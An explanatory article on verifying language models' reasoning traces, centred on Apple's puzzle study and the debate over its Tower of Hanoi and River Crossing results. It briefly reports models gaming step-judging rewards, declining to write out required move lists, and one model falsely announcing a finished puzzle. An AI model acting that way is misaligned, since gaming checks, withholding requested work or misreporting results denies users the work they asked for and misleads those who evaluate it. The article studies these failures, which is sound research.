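# Checking a model's reasoning trace to see whether it follows instructions step by step

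## What a reasoning trace is and what can be checked in it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or thinking, is the text a language model writes between the prompt and its final answer. Checking a trace means going through it step by step, often with a program, to see whether each step is correct and whether the steps follow the prompt's instructions. Prompts often include instructions about method, such as using a particular algorithm or avoiding a shortcut, and a correct result is only weak evidence that the model followed them.

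A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation for a single token has a fixed depth, so a problem that needs a long chain of dependent operations may not fit into it. The model gets around this limit by writing down partial results that later tokens build on.

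A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During training, DeepSeek prompted the first version to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program then gave two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. The rewards did not depend on what the model wrote between the reasoning tags. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

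Traces began as a prompting technique. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of worked solutions into the prompt, and large models wrote out their own steps and solved more problems. Late that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first full comparison between grading the result and grading the steps. A few months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A verifier model trained on those labels picked out correct solutions to 78.2% of a set of hard mathematics problems, more than a verifier trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also pointed to a safety benefit, since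 training on step labels rewards chains of thought that humans endorse. The reasoning models that followed were mostly trained by grading results instead. DeepSeek left out step-judging models because it had seen them exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning, and Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the prominent published recipes mainly reward the outcome.

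### What answer grading misses

Wei and colleagues printed two traces that show how a final answer can mislead a grader about the reasoning behind it. In the first, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. The model worked out that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting both groups from 36. The answer is correct only because 36 − 12 − 12 is also 12. In the second, Dan plants 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose. The model correctly set up 3 × 25 × 8 but wrote 300 instead of 600. A grader who sees only the answers would mark the first correct and the second wrong, although the reasoning in the second is much better.

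How often this happens depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers to school word problems and found one that the model had reached by chance (their main text counts two). They expected more such cases where the model picks from a few options. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined 50 correct answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions and found an incorrect chain of thought in 22% of them. Stronger models still reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24, or about one in six, contained a false step.

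Grading answers (outcome supervision) and grading steps (process supervision) also affect the model being trained differently. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained on those of its own solutions that ended in the right number with one trained to imitate complete solutions written by humans. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among the problems each model got right, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's traces and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed enough that the ranges around those two figures overlap, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Lightman and colleagues stress that step grading also shows where the mistake is in a flawed solution.

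### Four questions about one output

Grading the answer settles one question out of four:

1. Is the final answer correct?
2. Does the text, trace or answer, do what the prompt asked? This is instruction compliance.
3. Is the trace valid, meaning that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and the last step yields the answer?
4. Is the trace faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer?

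Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and orders the model to split 24 into 20 and 4. Here are four invented outputs.

| Trace | Answer | Correct? | Complies? | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 17 = 408 | 408 | yes | no | yes | unknown |
| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398 | 398 | no | yes | no | plausibly |
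| 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 408 | 408 | yes | yes | no | doubtful |

The output that ends in 398 uses the method the prompt ordered but contains an arithmetic error. Since that error accounts for the wrong answer, the trace may well be an accurate record of how the model reached it. In the last row, the answer is right but the written steps do not lead to it. Either a second error happened to cancel the first, or the model reached 408 some other way and did not use the written steps.

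The table omits valid traces with wrong answers because they cannot occur under the strict definition. When a study reports one, its checker does not test everything the definition requires. For example, Puduppully and colleagues' program checks that a step uses the right inputs, but not that it combines them with the right operation.

In ordinary use, a model can break an instruction and still get the right answer, or follow it and get the answer wrong. In *FINEREASON*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic puzzles such as Sudoku and had to add the instruction "Do not solve using programming", because without it the models tended to write a solver program. Using such a program would break the instruction even if the resulting grid was correct.

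Validity is hard to judge because real traces are closer to drafts than to proofs. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts about 19 places per trace where a model stops to check a recent step, and when the model revises a step, the revision is more likely to be right. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a trace fails if it contains a mistake that the model later repairs. Yeadon and colleagues let a model try an approach and drop it, but they count any false claim it makes along the way as an error. Uesato and colleagues asked their raters for the first "major mistake", which covers false information and any step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. The same trace can pass under one rule and fail under another, so validity rates from different studies cannot be compared directly.

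Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check, because the text alone cannot establish it. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of its steps, or write the steps after the answer, the gain from writing the steps first disappeared, and the model solved about 6% of the school problems instead of 14%. This suggests that the steps contribute to the answer, but it does not show that any particular trace records how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

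### The Tower of Hanoi, move by move

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the difference between obeying rules and following a procedure. It has three pegs, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a stack of disks on peg 0 with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to peg 2. A player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk of a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

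*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, represents each move as [disk, from, to], with disk 1 the smallest. Here is the three-disk solution from its prompt, with the disks on each peg after each move listed from bottom to top.

| Move | | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | [1,0,2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
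| 2 | [2,0,1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | [1,2,1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | [3,0,2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | [1,1,0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | [2,1,2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | [1,0,2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

A simulator is a program that keeps this table. Before each move, it checks that the peg numbers are between 0 and 2, the source peg holds a disk, the named disk is on top, and the disk will not land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compares the pegs with the goal.

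If move 2 is changed to [2,0,2], three checks pass because the pegs exist, peg 0 holds disks, and disk 2 is the top disk on peg 0. The fourth check fails because disk 1 is on peg 2. The simulator reports move 2 as the first failure, along with the rule it broke.

The first move to fail can come after the actual mistake. If move 2 stays the same and move 3 is changed to [1,2,0], move 3 is still legal, because disk 1 goes back to peg 0 and lands on the larger disk 3. The next move, [3,0,2], then fails because disk 3 is no longer on top. The mistake is in move 3, but the first failure is at move 4. On a long list, the gap could be much larger.

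Next, the procedure. The standard recursive algorithm moves n disks from one peg to another in three stages: move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move disk n to the target, then move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. It handles the smaller stacks in the same way, down to a single disk. For three disks starting on peg 0 it yields exactly the seven moves in the table. Compare this list:

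[1,0,1], [1,1,2], [2,0,1], [1,2,1], [3,0,2], [1,1,0], [2,1,2], [1,0,2]

The list moves disk 1 to peg 2 by way of peg 1, which takes one extra move. Every move is legal and the stack ends up where it should, so the list passes a simulator that does not require the shortest solution. Shojaee and colleagues did not require it. If the prompt had told the model to carry out the recursive algorithm, the list would have violated that instruction at the first move. To catch that, a checker has to compare the moves with the algorithm's output.

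Even a perfect match does not show which method the model used, because a well-known shortcut produces the same seven moves without recursion. On every odd-numbered move, the shortcut shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle (here 0, 2, 1 and back to 0). On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. Only the text around the moves in the output might show which method the model used.

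### Who or what does the checking

The most conclusive checks come from programs that encode a task's rules, such as simulators. Chen and colleagues turned the rules of their puzzles into code that validates every intermediate state. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated questions from formal logic so that a program could parse each chain of thought into a symbolic proof. Such programs catch errors that most readers would miss. In one of the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues use, a step should add the quantities Q and w. If the trace adds A and w, it fails the check, even though A and Q both equal 21 and the sum is correct. These programs only work for tasks whose rules someone can write down, which can be awkward even for puzzles. Chen and colleagues used a language model to turn the worded clues of their grid puzzles into code, then verified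 the result by hand.

A text-matching rule looks for a pattern of characters, such as a tag, a forbidden word or a list that begins with "moves =". DeepSeek used one when its model kept mixing Chinese and English, adding a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. Such rules take almost no compute but don't check meaning, so nonsense in the right language would have earned the full reward. They are also often used to prepare traces for other checkers, by splitting them into steps or extracting the move lists, and errors at this stage make the later judgements unreliable.

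Human annotators can follow an argument in any form, but they are expensive and disagree about where it goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, and 43% of the time on the exact step where the error occurred.

A second language model is cheap to run and can be applied to any trace, but its judgement is itself an unchecked prediction. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) had three models score each step and measured their agreement at 0.657, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned judge is opaque and that a model in training can learn to game it. The most telling evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who asked eight models to find errors in the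 physics traces, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer helped the models flag traces with wrong answers, but gave no detectable help on traces with a right answer and a false step. The researchers then told seven of the models that the wrong answer in each wrong-answer trace was the known correct one. The share of these traces that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the reasoning was unchanged.

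## Apple's puzzle study: checking every solution the model tried

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple released in June 2025, made this kind of checking widely known. Other researchers had already tested language models on puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues also ran a simulator on the solutions a model wrote down while it was still thinking, including the ones it later dropped. They reported that accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the result, which split AI researchers into two camps.

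Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model distilled from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's results wrong, blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. The accuracy figures therefore describe the models of early 2025, though the checking method is less dated.

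### Four puzzles with adjustable length

Each puzzle has a size, N, and a larger N makes the solution longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, N is the number of disks, and the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Checker Jumping takes place on a row of 2N + 1 cells. N red checkers start on the left and N blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap sides. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker may slide into the empty cell next to it, or jump over exactly one checker of the other colour to land in the empty cell. With two checkers of each colour, one solution runs:

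`RR_BB` → `R_RBB` → `RBR_B` → `RBRB_` → `RB_BR` → `_BRBR` → `B_RBR` → `BBR_R` → `BB_RR`

That is eight moves, and in general a puzzle with N checkers of each color takes (N + 1)² − 1. The rules allow no other length, though Shojaee and colleagues give this as the minimum. Every red checker has to get past every blue one, which takes N² jumps. The checkers have to advance 2N(N + 1) cells in total. Each jump covers two cells, so the jumps cover 2N² and leave 2N single-cell slides. The total is N² + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)² − 1.

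A player cannot take a move back, so a legal move can lose the game. From `RR_BB`, red can slide to `R_RBB` and then to `_RRBB`. Both moves are legal, but they leave no checker able to move. If a model tries a third move anyway, the simulator reports that move as the first failure, even though the second move made the puzzle unsolvable.

River Crossing has N actors and their N agents on the left bank of a river, and all of them have to reach the right bank. The boat can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 trips. (From six pairs upward a three-person boat is too small and the puzzle has no solution, which critics soon pointed out.)

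Blocks World uses stacks of lettered blocks. A player may move only the top block of a stack, either onto another block or to an empty position. Shojaee and colleagues always split the blocks alphabetically between two stacks, leave a third stack empty, and ask for a single stack that alternates blocks from the two halves. With four blocks, the start is A, B on one stack and C, D on the next, and the goal is D, B, C, A, reading from the bottom up. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, so the tests could go beyond 40 blocks.

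For each puzzle and size, Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 outputs per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 1.0, so the same prompt could lead to different solutions. Most of the results appear only as plots, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate the success rates by eye.

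### From a page of thinking to a list of verdicts

The prompt requires the final answer to include the complete list of moves, in the form "moves = [...]" for three of the puzzles. The model must also write out the complete list whenever it explores a possible solution in its thinking. This second requirement makes the traces checkable, since a simulator can execute a list of moves but not prose.

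The program then uses regular expressions (text-matching rules) to search the trace and the answer for anything that looks like a list of moves, either after "moves =" or as a bracketed list without it. It removes comments, standardizes the notation and discards matches with the wrong structure. It also records each list's position as a fraction of the trace's length. If a model writes the same list several times, the program keeps only the first copy.

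Each remaining list goes to the simulator for its puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi simulator makes the four checks described earlier. The Checker Jumping simulator checks that the checker is where the move says it is, that the target cell is empty, and that the checker moves forward by one cell or jumps over one opponent. The River Crossing simulator checks the boat's load, whether the passengers are on the boat's side of the river, and who is with whom in the boat and on both banks. The Blocks World simulator checks that the stacks exist and that the block is on top. Each simulator then compares the final position with the goal. If a list fails, the simulator records the move where it first failed and the kind of error.

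None of the simulators require the shortest solution. This makes no difference in Checker Jumping, where every legal solution has the same length. But the Blocks World prompt asks for "the minimum sequence of moves", and a model can break that instruction by using extra moves and still be marked correct.

In the published conference version, Shojaee and colleagues add that they filtered the outputs and analysed only those that followed the requested response format. This makes sense for measuring puzzle solving, since a simulator can't check a list it can't read. But a study of instruction following would need the outputs that were removed, because those are the ones in which the model didn't follow the format. A model could score 80% after filtering whether it always followed the format or often failed to.

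The extraction also depends on the model following instructions. If the model tries an approach in prose and abandons it without writing a list, the simulator has nothing to execute. Shojaee and colleagues print a River Crossing trace where this happens, with two actors, a1 and a2, and their agents, A1 and A2. After an earlier attempt fails, the model considers sending both agents across and drops the idea for a good reason. It then sends a1 and A1 across and brings A1 back. It wrongly rejects this position because a2 is now with A1 "without A2", although it has just listed A2 on the left bank with them. It makes the same mistake with the pairs reversed.

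Then it starts again with the very trips it had rejected, a1 and A1 across and A1 back, and this time finds nothing wrong with them. On the third trip it sends a2 and A2 across. This leaves a1 on the right bank with A2 and without A1, which really does break the rule. The model misses it, gets everyone over in five trips, pronounces the solution correct and submits it. (The note that Shojaee and colleagues attached to this error puts it on the left bank, which shows how easily a human checker slips too.)

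A simulator would correctly reject the submitted list, reporting trip three as the first failure. It would miss the two false alarms, because the model never wrote lists for the attempts it abandoned. Those false alarms matter more for understanding what went wrong. The standard prompt illustrates the format with a list of trips for this same case of two pairs, and that list happens to be a valid solution. Its first two trips, which send A2 and a2 across and bring A2 back, are one of the two openings the model rejected.

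Outside researchers can't run this kind of extraction on most leading models because it requires the raw trace. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models because their traces were available. For o3-mini, they could grade only the final answers. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now all withhold their reasoning models' raw traces.

### When correct solutions appear in the trace

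The trace findings come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. On easy puzzles, it usually wrote a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones. On medium puzzles, it wrote incorrect solutions first and a correct one towards the end. On hard puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions in its thinking. When it failed, it often settled on a wrong answer early and spent the rest of its tokens without abandoning it.

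For the Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues also divided each trace into consecutive segments and calculated the share of solutions in each segment that were correct. With one to four disks, this share fell or fluctuated as the trace went on. With five to seven disks, it rose slightly. With eight or more, it stayed close to zero.

Shojaee and colleagues call the pattern on easy puzzles "overthinking", a term already in use for models that keep going after they have the answer. The term fits, but the rule about duplicates exaggerates the decline in accuracy. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle has only one shortest solution. Once the model has written it, the rule removes further copies from the data, so any later list of moves that counts is either wrong or longer than necessary. A model that solves the puzzle at once, confirms the solution five times and makes one slip while confirming it is therefore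 recorded as writing one correct list followed by one incorrect list.

The paper prints a two-disk trace that is an almost pure example of this. The model finds the three-move solution immediately, then repeats it six more times, but the pipeline would record only one correct list near the start. The model also keeps returning to the description of the goal, which it quotes as "Peg 2: [ (bottom) 1 (top)", with the larger disk missing. If the quotation is accurate, the prompt was garbled, and it was reasonable for the model to check what the user wanted. A plot of when correct solutions occur can't distinguish such checking from aimless repetition, so someone has to read the trace.

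The finding on hard puzzles is more robust, since deleting duplicates can't hide a correct solution. It does depend on the model writing out each attempt in full, which takes at least 255 moves with eight disks. Models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was about to collapse, and then used fewer, with the sharpest drop in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues regard this as a limit on how reasoning models scale, because the outputs mostly ended far below the 64,000-token ceiling. Critics, beginning with *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), blamed output limits and the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles for much of the collapse, and Apple answered them in an appendix. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic Tower of Hanoi result with up to eight disks on Claude 3.7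 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models.

### Where the final answers first break a rule

The first failure moves show how far a model's final list gets before an illegal move. They come from the submitted answers, so they don't show what the model tried beforehand. They are still more informative than accuracy, because a list of 1,023 moves with one error gets the same accuracy score as a list that goes wrong immediately.

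In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first illegal move at around move 100. In River Crossing with three pairs, which requires 11 moves, its moves stayed legal only until about move 4. Yet it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which requires 31 moves, almost every time, so length alone can't explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the two puzzles differ in many other ways. For instance, every trip in River Crossing has to satisfy a condition on three groups of people at once.

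Shojaee and colleagues describe the result as 100 "correct moves" in the Tower of Hanoi, but the simulator established only that the moves were legal. A model can shuffle small disks for a long time without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal, and the move number of its first failure would keep rising. To find out how long a model stayed on course, a checker would have to compare its moves with the shortest solution and note where they first differ.

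Comparing puzzle sizes gives better evidence of whether the models were carrying out a procedure at all. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with 15 disks but got past move 100 with eight. This would be odd if they were executing the standard algorithm, because the two puzzles begin in the same way. The shortest solution for 15 disks starts by moving the eight smallest disks to another peg, and those 255 moves are the solution to the eight-disk puzzle with pegs 1 and 2 swapped. The first 100 moves are therefore no harder with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply their strategies inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

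The word "sometimes" limits what this finding can show. If a model had the same small chance of making a mistake on every move, whatever the size of the puzzle, some of its move lists would still fail before move 50 and others after move 100 by chance. Only a shift in the typical failure point would show that the number of disks changes what the model does. Failure points also varied widely. Reasoning models got further on average than their non-reasoning counterparts on all four puzzles, but their failure points mostly varied more, and on the largest puzzles the non-reasoning models occasionally lasted longer.

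### Giving the model the algorithm

The results so far leave open whether the models lacked a method or had one and couldn't carry it out. To find out, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm to the standard prompt and ran the test again. They expected this to help, since finding a solution should take much more computation than executing one. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

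The Apple researchers took this as evidence that reasoning models have trouble executing logical steps as well as finding a strategy. A post about the paper on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, said more bluntly that "these models can't follow algorithm steps". That would be an important result about following instructions. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably whether or not they call it reasoning. But the post's claim goes beyond what the experiment measured, because of how the prompts were worded.

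The Tower of Hanoi prompt contains pseudocode, an algorithm written in a mix of code and English. Its function, Solve, implements the three-stage recursion described earlier. The prompt also includes instructions for starting the function and a reminder to track which disk is on top of each peg. It ends with a statement that the model can use the algorithm "as a scratchpad" to help solve the problem step by step.

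The words "can use" make the algorithm optional. A model could ignore the pseudocode and solve the puzzle with the smallest-disk shortcut, or start on the recursion and switch to guessing halfway through, without disobeying the prompt. The prompt's actual requirements concern the complete lists of moves and the format of the answer, and the filter had already removed outputs that got the format wrong. Because no instruction required the model to follow the algorithm, the experiment could not record a failure to follow it.

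The grading would have missed such a failure anyway, because it used the same simulator as before. That simulator would pass a perfect list and fail one with an illegal move, whether the model had used the recursion or the shortcut.

Another problem with the comparison to the standard prompt is that the models probably already knew the algorithm. The printed two-disk trace mentions "the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi" and includes the same three stages, though the user prompt doesn't appear to have supplied them. If models were already using the recursion, both versions of the experiment tested the same thing, and similar scores would be expected.

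The recursion is also hard to execute by hand. Each call to Solve adds one move to the list, so ten disks require 1,023 calls, with up to ten open at the same time. The pegs also change roles at each level, so the target peg in one call becomes the spare peg in the next. Programming languages track all this automatically. A language model has to track it in its text or in its internal computation, and the prompt did not require it to write down the open calls or the position after each move. If the trace had listed the calls with their arguments, a program could have checked each one against the pseudocode, which it can't do from a list of moves alone.

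Shojaee and colleagues also wrote a prompt of this kind for Checker Jumping, but its pseudocode is hardly a "prescribed procedure". It describes a backtracking search, which makes a legal move, continues from the new position, and goes back to try something else if it reaches a dead end. The model therefore still has to do the searching that the supplied algorithm was meant to spare it. The pseudocode also relies on a helper function called TryMove without defining it, so the model has to guess what the function does before it can execute anything.

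Checking compliance would be harder here as well. In the Tower of Hanoi, a mismatch with the recursion's list of moves would at least prove that the model had not executed the recursion correctly. The final list from a backtracking search omits the moves that were undone, so a model that searched exactly as the pseudocode says and a model that remembered the solution could submit identical lists. A checker would have to examine the dead ends in the trace and whether the model explored them in the right order.

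The test does show that these models did not fail at the Tower of Hanoi for lack of an algorithm in the prompt. Whichever method they used, they could not produce a long enough run of correct moves, even when the prompt included a correct method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse with a simpler and stricter prompt. The prompt gives a rule for which disk to move at each step, based on the move's number in binary: the position of the last 1, counting from the right, is the number of the disk. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so disk 2 moves. The paper attributes the collapse to small random errors that add up over many moves, rather than to a failure of reasoning.

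*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a later study with an Apple co-author, changed both features of the prompt that made the original study hard to interpret. It gave models a winning strategy for Checker Jumping, which is to make any legal move that avoids a short list of losing patterns. One of these patterns, two red checkers stuck behind the empty cell, appears in the dead end `_RRBB`. The study also required the model to write out the whole board after every move, so a program can distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move followed by a badly copied board. For OpenAI's o4-mini, most errors in Checker Jumping were copying errors, while most errors in the Tower of Hanoi were badly chosen moves. In the lists that Shojaee and colleagues collected, both kinds of error appear as an illegal move, with no record of where the model thought the pieces were.

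## The dispute over what the puzzle failures meant

Within days of the paper's release, critics suggested that the models might have failed because they ran out of space, faced puzzles with no solution, or declined to write such long answers, rather than because of a limit on reasoning. The difference matters for instruction following because a model scores zero whether it runs out of space, declines the task or makes a wrong move.

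The most widely shared reply was a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He later called the comment "obvious satire" in a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, and the news site The Decoder reports that he described it as a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, dismissed it in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* as an "error-ridden joke" that people were still passing around as if it were convincing. But Lawsen had also found a real fault in Apple's River Crossing tests, and he posted a corrected version that admits some of the mistakes, so the comment's points are still worth considering individually.

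### Running out of space

Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write one Tower of Hanoi move. The table applies that estimate to Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

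No model could therefore have submitted a complete list for 13 or more disks. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), by three researchers at Pfizer, assumes eight tokens per move and reaches the same ceiling. It adds that thinking takes up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles. Even with those tokens included, a complete list for 12 disks would just fit.

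But accuracy collapsed long before that. In the first version of the comment, Lawsen explained this by assuming that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its thinking. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models actually began to fail. Readers objected that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts this and acknowledges that most models collapsed well short of the limit.

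Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to the published paper. They dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that with ten disks, the first illegal move typically comes within the first 100 or so moves, about 10% of the way through. With eight disks, it comes at around move 40 (15%) according to the reply, or around move 50 (20%) according to a later page of the appendix.

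This answer is good but limited. When a model runs out of space, its list stops, and the moves up to that point can all be legal, so a lack of space doesn't explain an illegal move at position 40. Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, but not about the ones where the collapse began. However, the early errors don't show that the model was making a serious attempt at the list.

### Puzzles with no solution

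The objection about River Crossing is correct. A boat for two people can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three can take at most five, and a boat for four can take any number. The boat in Apple's puzzles never held more than three people, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and the models scored zero on all of them.

Shojaee and colleagues now restrict the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They never use the word "unsolvable", and their appendix instead explains that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs onward, because the best boat size is then four. They argue that the correction leaves their main finding intact, since most models already fail at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 trips. They are right that the three-pair puzzle is solvable and that the failures there are real, but the correction removes any evidence about puzzles with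 six or more pairs.

Lawsen goes further and says that the models received zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment includes no output in which a model does so. Even if it did, a checker would need to know that the puzzle was unsolvable before giving credit, because models can also call solvable puzzles impossible. When Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without letting it run code, it failed at every nontrivial case, including five pairs with a three-person boat, and concluded in some outputs that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible".

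In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable cases. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 to 100 pairs with boats that held two to four people, running ten trials of each combination. The model reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst on five pairs with a three-person boat. It also used the most tokens on that case and the one with four pairs.

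The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is over, which takes 197 trips. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no trip can break the rule. With five pairs and a three-person boat, no such routine is available, and the model has to search. The replication therefore shows that a long list of moves is no obstacle when the pattern is simple, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested a different model, so it does not show that the models Apple tested could have solved the cases they failed.

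Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models fail at three pairs because few examples exist on the web. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, disputes this in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). Chan writes that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, on Wikipedia and elsewhere, under the puzzle's usual names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Chan found that models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names instead of "actors and agents". Sometimes a model submitted a correct list, which answer grading would count as a success, although its trace had never arrived at a solution. This suggests that the model had memorised the list.

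### Declining to write out the moves

The most interesting objection for instruction following came from reading the outputs. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1. With ten disks, the model recalls the standard solution in its trace, calculates that it takes 1,023 moves, and writes that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It then looks for a shortcut and doesn't find one. Goedecke argues that somewhere past eight or nine disks, the test stops measuring whether a model can work through the moves and starts measuring whether it can invent a way around them.

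Others saw the same behavior in other models. When Chan reproduced the Tower of Hanoi test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped working through the moves at nine disks and above. It wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then submitted a wrong list of moves. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chatbot app, called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and regularly refused to attempt it. Lawsen quotes a model output, from someone else's replication, that breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

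This would explain why the models used fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles, which Apple interpreted as a limit on how reasoning scales. Chan considers it a sign of good judgement. Perhaps it is, but the prompt required the complete list of moves, so a model that declines to write it has not followed the instructions.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear case of failure through a wrong move. It prints an output from Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The moves are correct up to move 22. Move 23 puts disk 5 on a peg that holds the smaller disk 3. Disk 5 was also the wrong disk to move, since every odd-numbered move in the shortest solution belongs to disk 1. After 40 more invalid moves, the output reports at move 63 that all the disks have arrived, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

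Qwen3-4B tried to follow the instruction but wasn't accurate enough. A model that declines may have the accuracy, so its score doesn't measure how far it could have got. The two failures also need different remedies. Goedecke expects that prompting or extra training for persistence would get a model through a thousand simple steps, but a model that loses track of the disks needs a better way of tracking them. A user can also see an open refusal, but may mistake a wrong list for a finished job when the model claims success.

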